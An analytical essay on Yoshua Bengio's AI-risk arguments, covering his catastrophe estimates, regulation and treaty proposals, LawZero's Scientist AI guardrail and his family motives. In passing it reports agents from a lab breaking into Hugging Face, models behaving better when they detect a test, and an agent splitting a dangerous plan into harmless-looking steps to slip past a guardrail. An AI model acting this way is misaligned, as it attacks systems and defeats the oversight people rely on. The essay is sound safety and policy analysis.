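Bengio explained the thinking behind this in his August 2023 blog post. He distinguishes a scientist's caution, which means claiming only what the evidence supports, from a decision-maker's, which means taking precautions before the evidence is complete if waiting could mean irreversible damage. He credits the distinction to Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance. Bengio thinks AI researchers, who can usually run another experiment, are badly prepared for a question on which they have no statistics and no chance to try again.

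His example dates from 1939, when physicists did not know whether splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction, and so whether an atomic bomb was possible. Enrico Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Leo Szilard did not argue with the number, but he thought the conservative thing was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and prepare. By Szilard's account, their colleague Isidor Rabi told Fermi that 10% is not a remote possibility if one may die of it.

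This story is persuasive because Fermi himself ran the first reactor in Chicago three years later. It is also slightly unfair, because nine out of ten 10% chances come to nothing and few people retell those cases. Szilard's precautions had mixed results. He urged physicists to keep their findings secret, but a French group published anyway. He then helped persuade President Roosevelt to support uranium research, for fear that Germany would build a bomb first. The United States went on to build one, though Germany never came close.

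In the same post, Bengio wrote that predicting certain doom and ridiculing other people's fears as science fiction are both incompatible with an open mind, which should give some weight to every view consistent with facts and logic. He included himself among those who had taken strong positions and needed the reminder.

### Where his own estimate came from

Two months earlier, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio had answered the complaint that extinction scenarios are too uncertain to bother with. He replied that "uncertain" does not mean "unlikely". A large asteroid hitting the Earth next year is unlikely, because astronomers have tracked the large asteroids and can estimate that the probability is low. A scenario is uncertain if it is broadly plausible but lacks detail, and he thought the sensible response was to work out the details. He called this attitude "agnostic prudence".

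He also proposed a way to estimate the risk. Experts would give probabilities for four statements, assuming that society made no relevant changes:

- A: Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: If A is true, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: If A is true, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
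- D: If A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk of catastrophe is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent.

Bengio gave his own figures that July to *Background Briefing*, a programme of the Australian public broadcaster ABC. According to an ABC article reposted by the blog theworker1891 (2023), he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at "around, like, 20 per cent". He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, a more than 50% chance that AI or people would turn it against humanity on a large scale, and "maybe 50 per cent" for holding off such attacks. Multiplying these gives 12.5% if the middle figure is exactly 50%, and 20% if it is 80%, which "more than 50%" allows. His estimate is therefore consistent with his three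 guesses, but it depends heavily on the middle one. His confidence in his timetable of 5 to 20 years also varied, from 95% in the FAQ to 90% in the August post.

The 20% figure has since circulated without its inputs. The If Anyone Builds It website accompanies a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Its page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes the figure and Bengio's plea for someone to convince him not to worry, but omits the three steps.

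### One per cent of eight billion

Bengio's smaller but better-known figure of 1% is a hypothetical, not an estimate. In an interview with the Wall Street Journal, reported by Fortune (2025) on 1 October, he said that for the very worst events, "even if there was only a 1% chance", the risk would be unacceptable. He was talking about extinction, but also about "less radical" catastrophes such as the destruction of democracies. The quotation reappears in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, a version of the same story from May 2026. Bengio himself repeated the point that month, on a podcast summarised by 80000_Hours (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*. He drew a fairly mild conclusion there, that with so much at stake, researchers should try several technical approaches.

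This is a precautionary argument, which holds that a small chance of a very large harm is enough reason to act before there is proof. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War. That figure is an average over a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does. It leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and the same calculation does not work for the destruction of democracies, which has no fixed death toll.

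Eighty million expected deaths are a good reason to look for precautions, but they do not show that any particular precaution is worth taking. That also depends on whether the 1% estimate is meaningful, how far the precaution would lower the risk, and what people would lose from the delay.

The probability of catastrophe is the weakest part of Bengio's warnings. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that people in the industry share best guesses, which they call p(doom). La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports several of these guesses from Hinton and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a July 2024 blog post, Bengio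 relies instead on a survey of AI researchers.

| Who | Estimate | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, July 2023 | About 20% | A catastrophic outcome | Human-level AI within ten years, otherwise open |
| Median AI researcher, December 2023 survey | 5% | Extinction-level harm | — |
| Hinton, 2024 | More than 50% | The "existential threat" | — |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years |
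| Christiano, September 2026 | 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover, if laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes | — |

Hardly any two rows measure the same thing, and Hinton's two figures come from the same year. Bengio trusts expert surveys about as much as he trusts economists' long-range forecasts, and writes that surveys are not enough to drive policy by themselves. The weakness of these numbers matters less with a threshold of 1%, because the argument works equally well whether the true figure is 5% or 50%. But only the arguments about AI itself could change the mind of a sceptic who thinks the figure is far below 1%.

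To lower the risk, the FAQ suggests limiting access. Bengio reasons that if a thousand times fewer people could use a dangerous system, the risk would fall by almost as much. If every user is equally likely to cause the disaster and they act independently, his Australian figures imply that the cut would reduce his 20% to about 0.04%, a factor of roughly 500. But this applies to danger from many unknown users. Limiting access does little to prevent an accident at the laboratory that built the system, which is where the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from. Bengio also takes seriously the fear that governments might put everyone under surveillance to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He answers that authoritarian governments make worse decisions because nobody can check them, so protecting democracy also reduces the risk.

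### Delay also costs lives

In July 2024, Bengio argued that it may be worthwhile to "find the cure for cancer a bit later", because even doubling life expectancy would not justify risking everyone's life and freedom. He was responding to people who want faster progress and object that, if AI is going to cure diseases, slowing it down kills patients who would have been saved.

The strength of this reply depends on how long "a bit" is. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, and a generous assumption is that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths. On that assumption, a precaution that eliminated a 1% risk of extinction would save 80 million expected lives, enough to justify a delay of about eight years. A precaution that only reduced the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save eight million, and a one-year delay would lose more than that. The case for delay is weaker if we also count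 other diseases, and much stronger if we count future generations.

Bengio also says that those who argue for speed are often very rich people and lobbyists with money at stake. This may be true, but it does not answer their argument. He gives a better reply in the FAQ, where he writes that specialised AI systems are much safer than general ones and that society should speed up the useful specialised ones. Work on medical AI could then continue while the most powerful general systems were delayed, and the delay would lead to deaths only where a cure depended on one of those general systems.

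### Any remote disaster

Another objection is that the same reasoning would justify stopping almost anything. Leben begins *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* with a 2008 lawsuit by a German chemist who tried to stop CERN, the European physics laboratory, from switching on its new collider because he feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The title refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it, however small, would outweigh everything else.

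Bengio replies that 5% is not a tiny probability and that nobody needs to treat the loss as infinite. When the loss is finite, a tiny probability gives a reasonable expected value: a one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight expected deaths, fewer than have died on some large construction projects. Problems arise when people multiply tiny probabilities by astronomical numbers of future lives. Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds that people can reason tolerably well about chances of 1 in 100, or even 1 in 10,000 with practice, but mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion.

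Besides the size of the probability, the collider differed from AI in that physicists had a good reason to think it safe. Cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth with more energy for billions of years without destroying it. Bengio asks for comparably strong evidence about AI before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. His critics would say that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, since few new technologies could have met such a standard in advance. An estimate of the probability will not settle who should bear that burden.

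### Playing dice

Bengio can also be blunt, and he was from the beginning. In autumn 2023 he recorded a podcast with the journalist Garrison Lovely, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*. Lovely asked about Google co-founder Larry Page, who had reportedly called it "speciesist" to oppose superintelligent AI. Bengio said that this gave him the creeps. He said that building machines that care about what they want rather than what people want was "playing dice with humanity's future" and should be a crime, like human cloning. Asked what the crime would be, he said working towards AIs that could overpower people and have "their own self interest by design".

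Bengio used the phrase for the few people who want machines to be independent of humanity, although the episode's title applies it to AI laboratories in general. He said the companies' hope of building AI that is both powerful and safe was a reasonable plan, provided somebody solved the technical and political problems. He also said he did not know whether a smarter species would mean extinction, an outcome he called "hopefully, unlikely", and he presented regulation as a kind of insurance policy.

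He did worse at acknowledging disagreement. He dismissed the complaint that existential risk is speculative as "dishonest", and said that calling the risk a distraction from present harms was "not an honest argument". Yet he had asked both sides to be humble only that August. Critics such as Mitchell and Petty may be wrong, but he gave no reason to think they were insincere.

### Did he change, or did events?

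The 2026 interviews sound harsher still, though some of that comes from the headlines. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* carried Bengio's 15 September interview with the news agency AFP, in which he said companies were saying that "this is going too fast, that we're losing control". The next day, BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) presented the phrase as his own. This is not a complete distortion, because he went on to say that people like him had long expected this. He also told AFP that the destruction of humanity was "one extreme" and turned to the more ordinary example of a banking system shutting down.

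Futurism headlined its story on Bengio's Wall Street Journal interview *Godfather of AI Says We’re Barreling Straight Toward Human Extinction*. This went further than the quotation beneath it, in which Bengio made a conditional claim that it is dangerous if people build machines that are much smarter than humans and want to preserve themselves.

In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, from 24 November 2026, Bengio calls for an end to "this crazy advance" and compares the stakes to those of a war that is "not yet in front of us, but it's coming". The only people he mentions who disagree are those "in denial" about how intelligent machines have become. He still does not predict doom. He calls himself an optimist by nature, points out how quickly governments reacted to the pandemic, and thinks the danger might even push humanity into a better world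 without war. In January he had told Fortune that he was much more optimistic about a technical solution.

Bengio says he is responding to events. He told CBS that he now expects things to go wrong earlier than he did before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had already shifted his view. LawZero has switched to research that could produce results sooner. His writing supports his explanation. Four days before speaking to AFP, he published a patient, explanatory post in which he asked why the agents misbehaved before considering what to do about it, so he has probably not given up on measured language.

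Events do not explain why he gives his opponents so little room, and he was already doing so in 2023. CBS edited its interview for length and clarity, which may have removed qualifications, so comparing it closely with the full radio transcripts is risky. The clearest change is in what he can truthfully concede. In June 2023 he could agree with Altman that current systems were very unlikely to escape human control, but since the Hugging Face break-in he would have to qualify that answer too.

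## The laws, regulators and treaties he asks for

Bengio told the BBC in May 2023 that companies building powerful AI products should have to register. He said governments should track and audit what those companies do, which he called the minimum that governments do for aeroplanes, cars or pharmaceuticals. He also wanted people who work closely with the systems to have some form of certification, including ethics training, which he said computer scientists do not usually get. He opposed giving AI powers to the military.

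Registration would let a government know who is building powerful AI, and audits would let it check whether a company's claims about its systems are true. Certification would give individual engineers professional duties like a doctor's, which offer some protection when refusing a reckless order. The BBC does not quote Bengio on who would set the standard or how powerful a product would have to be for the rules to apply.

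Over the next two days he described the regulator he wanted. On The New Yorker Radio Hour he said legislatures should appoint a professional body of experts to find the best ways of protecting the public, rather than dictate the details themselves. On Democracy Now! he said this body should monitor and validate AI systems and control access to dangerous ones. It would have to change its rules whenever the technology advanced or new kinds of malicious user appeared. Democracies already regulate aviation and medicines in roughly this way. In AI, however, many of the people with the necessary knowledge work for the companies, and Bengio did not explain on air how a regulator would attract them or stay independent of their employers. When Goodman asked who was proposing models of regulation that might work, Bengio spent his answer rebutting Petty and named nobody.

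He was more systematic in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which he presented to a US Senate subcommittee that July. It lists four things that governments can influence:

- access, meaning who can use or alter a powerful system and under what supervision;
- misalignment, meaning how far the system departs from what people intend;
- raw intellectual power, which depends on the algorithms, the computing power and the training data;
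- scope of actions, meaning what the system can affect in the world.

A very capable model with few users and no internet connection might be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can download. Bengio asks for so many measures because a licence for developers does little to limit what a finished system can reach.

Some of his proposals would affect ordinary internet users. In his June 2023 FAQ, he wanted governments to ban counterfeit human identities as severely as counterfeit money, and to require in-person registration for internet accounts that let their owners act online. These rules would make it harder to run thousands of fake identities, but also harder for dissidents to stay anonymous, which is in tension with his aim of protecting democracy.

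### Aeroplanes, medicines, the climate and the bomb

The comparison with aeroplanes and medicines mainly answers people who think regulating AI would be strange or hostile. Airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an aviation authority has certified it, and hardly anyone considers this hostile to aviation. Bengio took the comparison further in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum in December. He wanted to require developers of potentially catastrophic AI to prove their systems safe, as drug companies must. They would have to satisfy the regulator before fully training such a system, not just before releasing it. The regulator would also hold a one-way off-switch. Governments would then not have to find every flaw themselves, and companies would have a strong reason to pay for safety research.

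Drug trials work because patients take the same molecule that doctors tested, whereas people can alter an AI model after its release. In his own statement, Bengio mentions that it took only a few hundred dollars to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. The demand for proof before training is even harder to meet, because nobody can test a system that does not exist yet. The evidence would have to come from theory or from smaller models, and Bengio had just learned from GPT-4 how much a larger model could surprise him. He suggested using computing power as a rough substitute, with regulators requiring registration only above a certain amount of training computation and moving that threshold as methods improved.

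Bengio argued in the FAQ that a technology with more than 100 million users was far enough along to regulate, and that licensing, reporting and audits can apply to any dangerous technology, whatever form it takes. Rules on biological agents, for instance, need not name every pathogen. He was answering an objection he had once shared, that nobody could have written aviation safety rules before the Wright brothers flew.

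He uses climate change mostly to argue against giving up. "It's never too late to improve," he told the BBC, saying that people have put a lot of carbon into the atmosphere but can still decide what to do next. That is true of warming, where every tonne avoided reduces the damage, but it fits loss of control badly because the event he fears could be sudden and permanent, leaving nothing to improve. Climate change is also a discouraging precedent, since global emissions were still rising in 2023, three decades after governments agreed the first climate treaty.

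Remnick raised a different problem, that people can see dried-up rivers but few understand even the basics of AI. Bengio replied that countries would negotiate out of self-interest, but he did not address the public's lack of understanding. He did so in a 2024 talk in Montreal, described in *AI development is like speeding in a car* (Lowey, 2024), where he called wider awareness of the risks the most important factor in getting society to act. That had taken decades with the climate, he said, and "we may not have 30 years" with AI.

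Bengio's model for AI treaties is nuclear arms control. He told Remnick that the United States, the Soviet Union and to some extent China reached agreements because each wanted to avoid an outcome in which everyone lost. This supports his argument that enemies can restrain themselves without liking each other. But the first treaty restricting nuclear tests came in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima, and the first agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles came in 1972. Bengio estimated in his FAQ that superhuman intelligence was 5 to 20 years away, so an AI treaty reached at the same pace could easily come too late.

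Bombs are also much easier to keep track of than software, as Bengio says in the FAQ, because nuclear material and the equipment to make a weapon from it are hard to get, while anyone can download a program. In the December statement, he proposed watching the hardware. "Governments know where uranium is," he wrote, and they should likewise know where the most advanced models are, along with the chips and data centres that can train them. Such tracking is feasible as long as training needs enormous buildings full of specialised chips, but it fails once a developer publishes a model's connection strengths for anyone to copy, because the model is then on countless machines. Bengio therefore wanted a regulator rather than a company's chief executive to decide whether a powerful model could be published this way.

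### The "humanity defense organization"

Bengio doubted that any of this would happen in time. He told the senators in July that if human-level AI arrived within five years, scientists, regulators and international organisations would most likely need longer than that to deal with the threats. In a blog post, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he asked whether the world should have a "plan B" in case regulation failed.

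The plan is best known as a "humanity defense organization", a phrase from the headline of a written interview, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio*. Bengio proposed several highly secure laboratories in different democracies rather than a single headquarters. They would study alignment and develop countermeasures, some of them secret, against rogue AI systems and people who misuse AI. They would also try to build safe, very capable AI to help with the defence.

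His essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), in the Journal of Democracy, gives the reasons for this design. A company would keep its discoveries to itself and be tempted to sacrifice safety, since an AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has fewer commercial uses. A single government might use the results to dominate other countries or its own opponents. So democracies would pay for the laboratories together and agree to rule out such aims. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and perhaps pool computing power, and a link to the United Nations would help prevent a few rich countries from keeping all the power. In the FAQ he had compared a similar idea to a combination of the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, and CERN, where many countries share the cost of physics research.

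If one of several laboratories loses control of its system, or an authoritarian government seizes it, the others can still respond. But having more laboratories also creates more places where something can go wrong. If each of five laboratories independently has a 5% chance of letting a dangerous system leak, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The network is worth having only if the other four could contain the damage, and nobody knows whether they could. Bengio warned in December that, without progress on control, such work must not start a race and create the threat it was meant to prevent.

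The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization* quotes Bengio as saying that, in the meantime, regulation can make a catastrophe less likely or, equivalently, delay it, and may limit the damage.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to enacting much of what Bengio wanted. Senate Bill 1047 applied to the largest models, those costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to publish a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

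In the Montreal talk, Bengio named transparency and liability as two of the bill's main strengths. Transparency meant companies would have to publish their safety plans and the law would protect whistleblowers. Liability meant a company's scientists and lawyers would expect to lose in court if the company behaved unreasonably given what people knew about the risks. According to Lowey, Bengio liked that this gave companies an incentive to behave without telling them exactly how to develop AI, and he thought it would stimulate innovation.

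This was a lighter demand than he had made to the Senate less than a year earlier, when he wanted developers to prove safety in advance. He did not say that he had given up on prior approval, and he may have been supporting the bill that existed. But liability is poorly suited to the worst outcomes he warns about. It deters a company from harms it could pay for, and a court cannot compensate anyone for an extinction. Even a much smaller disaster could cost more than the company is worth, and its owners would not bear the losses beyond that amount.

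Bengio blamed the large technology companies for lobbying against any government intervention. He also feared that the Canadian federal government's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which had stalled, would not pass. It died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Five months later he launched LawZero, with $30 million according to Fortune, and put much of his effort into changing the technology itself. He had already written in the 2023 FAQ that he was "quite confident" people could build a superhuman AI that only answered questions, with no goals and no wish to preserve itself. LawZero calls its version Scientist AI.

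Chatbots learn to imitate human writing and please raters, neither of which is the same as telling the truth. Bengio wants his design to avoid this fault by training a system to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. "If we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety," he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in April 2026.

Such a system would consider many possible theories of how the world works and give each one a weight according to how well it explained the evidence. To answer a question, it would combine what all the theories implied:

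P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum covers all the theories, so the system never has to rely entirely on the one it rates most probable. This matters most when the system works as a guardrail for other AIs. An agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit people have set.

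Suppose the limit is 1% and there are only two theories. The first has a weight of 90% and gives a 0.1% chance of harm. The second has a weight of 10% and gives a 30% chance. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%, so the guardrail blocks the action. A system that used only the more likely theory would have allowed it. The formula reflects Bengio's own attitude to risk, in which a minority view can decide the matter if the outcome it predicts is bad enough.

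BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* calls Scientist AI an "AI babysitter". It is not yet clear whether it can keep up with the AI it supervises. No computer can list every theory of the world, so a neural network has to approximate the sum over them, and its errors are likely to be worst for rare and unfamiliar disasters, which are the ones that matter here. Somebody also has to define "harm" precisely enough for a machine to estimate it, and an agent might split a dangerous plan into steps that each look harmless. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) was still describing what Scientist AI "is expected to" do for today's leading models, which suggests a research programme rather than a finished product.

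In the FAQ, Bengio warned that anyone could write a short program around a safe question-answerer and turn it into an agent, as Auto-GPT did with ChatGPT. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Bengio now thinks he can make a capable agent out of the honest predictor without losing its safety guarantees. If this works, it removes the main commercial objection to the design, which is that companies want agents. But turning the predictor into an agent also removes the simplest reason for trusting it, which was that it took no actions.

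Bengio became more optimistic as the research progressed. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports him saying in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate". The change came from a line of thought, rather than a single breakthrough, that convinced him a solution existed and that people could build it "in a reasonable number of years". He admitted that few others who worry about catastrophic risk agree with him. His confidence deserves some weight because he has been right about neural networks when most of his field was wrong, but he is also judging his own invention. He was talking about whether a safe design is possible, not whether companies would adopt it. At Davos the year before, he had said they were investing heavily in agents because "that's where they can make the fast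 buck".

### Rivals, cheats and large companies

The most common objection to all of Bengio's proposals is that nobody will slow down while a rival keeps going. He has heard it from the companies themselves. He told Goldman that leaders at the big laboratories often share his worries, but that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good. He thinks "motivated cognition" helps them to believe it. His answer for companies is that common rules would keep a careful firm from losing out to a reckless one. For states, he relies on the self-interest that produced arms control. In 2026 he saw signs of that self-interest, telling the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed national security agencies in several countries, including the United States and China. Such alarm may help his case, but an agency that fears a rival's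 AI may also want a better one of its own.

A country could also sign a treaty and cheat. Bengio replies in the FAQ that secret projects would probably have less money and fewer of the best scientists, and that other governments could detect and punish them. In December 2023 he suggested excluding from the AI supply chain any country that refused to sign. This could be a serious threat, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. It would work much better against a small country than against the United States or China, without which no agreement would mean much.

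The failure of the pause letter is little evidence that a halt would be unenforceable, because the letter was only a request. "No one paused," according to a 2025 newspaper profile of Bengio quoted by OODA Loop. Companies instead spent hundreds of billions of dollars on more advanced models. Nobody has tried a law backed by inspections of data centres. Bengio does not claim that such a law would hold for ever, but he values delay because it gives researchers more time to find a safe design.

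Regulation may also favour large firms, which can afford the lawyers and auditors. Bengio accepts this danger, and wrote in the FAQ that new policies must not add to the power of a few companies. Computing thresholds help by sparing most small developers, and he would leave specialised, low-risk systems largely alone. Nearly all of the industry opposed SB 1047, which is evidence against the idea that it wants regulation to shut out competitors. The objection is much stronger against his limits on publishing powerful models. Free models are the main cheap alternative to the ones that large companies sell, so restricting them would help those companies regardless of intent. Bengio's remedy is to put the most powerful systems under public control, but this offers no protection until public laboratories exist.

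A safe design does not stop other people from building unsafe ones, as Bengio acknowledges. He wrote in 2023 that a recipe for safe AI was not enough without political conditions that made people follow it, and he told Goldman that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands for political reasons". LawZero has appointed a board that can decide with whom it shares its work, but the board has no say over what OpenAI builds. Its members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Critics cited by Wiblin add that leading systems are advancing so quickly, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may come too late to matter. That is a reason to want laws as well as a safe design, and Bengio still asks for both.

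### What governments have adopted

More of the 2023 list exists in late 2026 than a sceptic would have predicted, though most of it is in Europe.

| What Bengio asked for | Closest measure in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of developers | EU developers must notify the European Commission of the largest models | No equivalent in US federal law |
| Audits | The Commission can evaluate models itself; Illinois has an audit law | Coverage depends on where a company operates |
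| Certification and ethical training of staff | No licence for AI engineers in Europe or North America | Nearly everything |
| An expert regulator with flexible rules | The EU's AI Office | The law behind it took over three years to pass |
| Proof of safety before training | — | No government demands it |
| Public safety plans, protection for whistleblowers | California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | No special liability for catastrophes |
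| Treaties like those on nuclear arms | A Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights | No limits on what anyone may build |

The European rules come closest to what he described on air. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, order them to withdraw a model from the market and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

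Even so, Bengio wanted companies to carry the burden of proof, and the Act puts it on the Commission. A company may release a model without permission, and the Commission has to find a reason to intervene. The Act also mainly covers products on the European market, so it may do little to regulate systems that a company is still testing in-house, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

US President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report their largest training runs, and Bengio called it an important first step. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Internationally, governments have held summits and commissioned the safety report that Bengio chairs, which informs them but has no legal force.

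The public laboratory has made the most surprising progress of all his proposals. On 16 September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to CAN$300 million for LawZero. LawZero says the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. The figure is a maximum, though some coverage left out the words "up to". The full sum, roughly US$215 million, would be about seven times the US$30 million that LawZero started with, but around a thousandth of the hundreds of billions that companies have spent. In 2023 Bengio asked for investment on the scale of the space programme.

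The grant also tests his old warning about government money. LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures, BetaKit reports. Two democracies now fund it, a small version of the multilateral funding he proposed, and their ministers talk about it largely in terms of national advantage. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, wants the next generation of AI built "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, speaks of "technological sovereignty". Bengio wrote in his 2023 essay that the laboratories should probably share some of their safety methods with every country, including undemocratic ones, but his new backers have not promised to allow this.

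## What he says about his children and grandchild

Bengio has said many times that love for his family moved him to work on AI safety. His known remarks about his children and grandchild come from blog posts, print interviews, talks, a government training video and podcasts not produced by broadcasters. Many circulate as video or audio, but none is known to have aired on radio or television.

Bengio mentions no relatives in the full transcript of *The New Yorker Radio Hour*. The programme notes for his interviews with CBC's *Front Burner*, *The Current* and the BBC World Service don't mention any either, but these notes are a few sentences long and would probably have left out a passing remark about a grandson, so an old recording could still contain a mention of his children or grandchild.

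### From the blog post to the podcasts

The earliest reference is in the August 2023 blog post about his change of mind on AI risk. Bengio wrote that his grandchild, then 20 months old, was "very present in my thoughts and emotions". He wrote that he could not rationally reject the possibility of a catastrophe or ignore his empathy for the boy and everyone else it might harm. Some days he wished he could brush such thoughts away.

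*Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don't regulate AI* is a print interview for the science news site Live Science, apparently from autumn 2024. In it, Turner asked Bengio what had made him call for a pause on his life's work. Bengio said it was hard "to go against your own church". He had known about the bad scenarios but assumed people would find a way round them, until thinking about his children's future made him decide to act differently.

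He told the story at more length in his TED talk of 8 April 2025, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*. It opens with his son Patrick, aged three or four, playing with letter blocks and suddenly connecting the syllable "pa" with his own name. Bengio used the scene to argue that growing capabilities give a child agency, the power to choose and act, and that agency brings joy. He then moved to January 2023, when his grandson Clarence was playing with the same old toys while Bengio played with ChatGPT. A machine now seemed to have mastered language too, sooner than he had expected.

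In the same talk he compared AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog. He quoted the passage two months later in *Introducing LawZero*. In it, his children, his grandchild and his students are in the car with him, and he asks the audience, "Who is beside you in the car?"

Most of the later references repeat one of these ideas. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), an April talk to AI researchers, he said that "love, not fear" had made him change direction. In October, the interviewer in the Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by Yoshua Bengio* (2025), a training video for federal civil servants, brought up his family and asked what adults should tell the young. In January 2026 he told Goldman that the danger "kind of exploded in my face thinking about my children". He described the same period on the podcast Silicon Valley Girl,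 and The Singju Post published the transcript in February. In April he told Wiblin that he wanted his children to have a future and to live in a democracy.

Some of Bengio's remarks about his family are only about work. Newser's *AI Pioneer Has Advice for Young Grandson* (2025) reports that Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast The Diary of a CEO, asked Bengio what career advice he would give his grandson, by then four. "Work on the beautiful human being that you can become," Bengio replied. On Silicon Valley Girl he said he would encourage his grandson to go to college but would not steer him towards a career. He added that one of his own sons does machine learning research. A four-year-old in early 2026 would start college around 2040, so Bengio seems to think there may well be colleges then.

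Bengio talks about his family to explain why he changed course, to show that he is sincere, and to give other people a reason to act. The table lists his main purpose each time.

| Date | Medium | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Blog post | Sincerity |
| About autumn 2024 | Print interview | Explaining his change |
| 8 April 2025 | TED talk | Explaining his change; a reason for others to act |
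| 22 April 2025 | Talk to researchers | Explaining his change |
| June 2025 | Blog post | Sincerity |
| 9 October 2025 | Government training video | Explaining his change; a reason for others to act |
| December 2025 | Independent podcast | None of these (career advice) |
| January 2026 | Print interview | Explaining his change |
| February 2026 | Independent podcast | Explaining his change; a reason for others to act |
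| April 2026 | Independent podcast | A reason for himself and others to act |

### What changed between 2019 and 2023

Bengio has given his family a larger role in his account over time. In the 2023 post, he says ChatGPT, GPT-4 and his own research changed his mind, and he mentions his grandchild only near the end, when describing the feelings that followed. By April 2025 he was telling researchers that love for his children had "forced me into this".

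The two versions can both be true if the technology changed his beliefs and his family led him to act on them. He made roughly that distinction in 2023, when he wrote that he had understood the case for danger intellectually but had not digested it emotionally. People also tend to simplify their memories, and a scene with a toddler and a chatbot is easier to remember, and to describe on stage, than a gradual change in one's forecasts.

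Love cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Bengio already had children when he read Stuart Russell's book in 2019, and he carried on as before. He then thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, so the danger mostly concerned people he would never meet. By 2023 he also had a grandson, Clarence, and expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, when the boy would be between about 6 and 21. Without the new forecast, he would have had no more reason to worry about Clarence than he had had about Patrick.

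### Sincerity

Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero*, "What really moves me is not fear for myself but love". Statements like this about his motives counter a suspicion that he wants attention or is simply frightened, and there is no reason to doubt them.

His remarks about his family also don't prove much. Nearly everyone loves their children, including people who build the systems he fears and people who find his fears absurd. His willingness to argue against his own past work is better evidence of sincerity, though his sincerity isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

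### A reason for other people to act

Bengio also asks listeners to think about the people they love. In the civil service video, he said that once people accept that a risk is unacceptable, they should ask, "What can I do for the people I love?" On Silicon Valley Girl, he warned that if everyone remains a passive observer, the world may go in a direction listeners would not want for their children.

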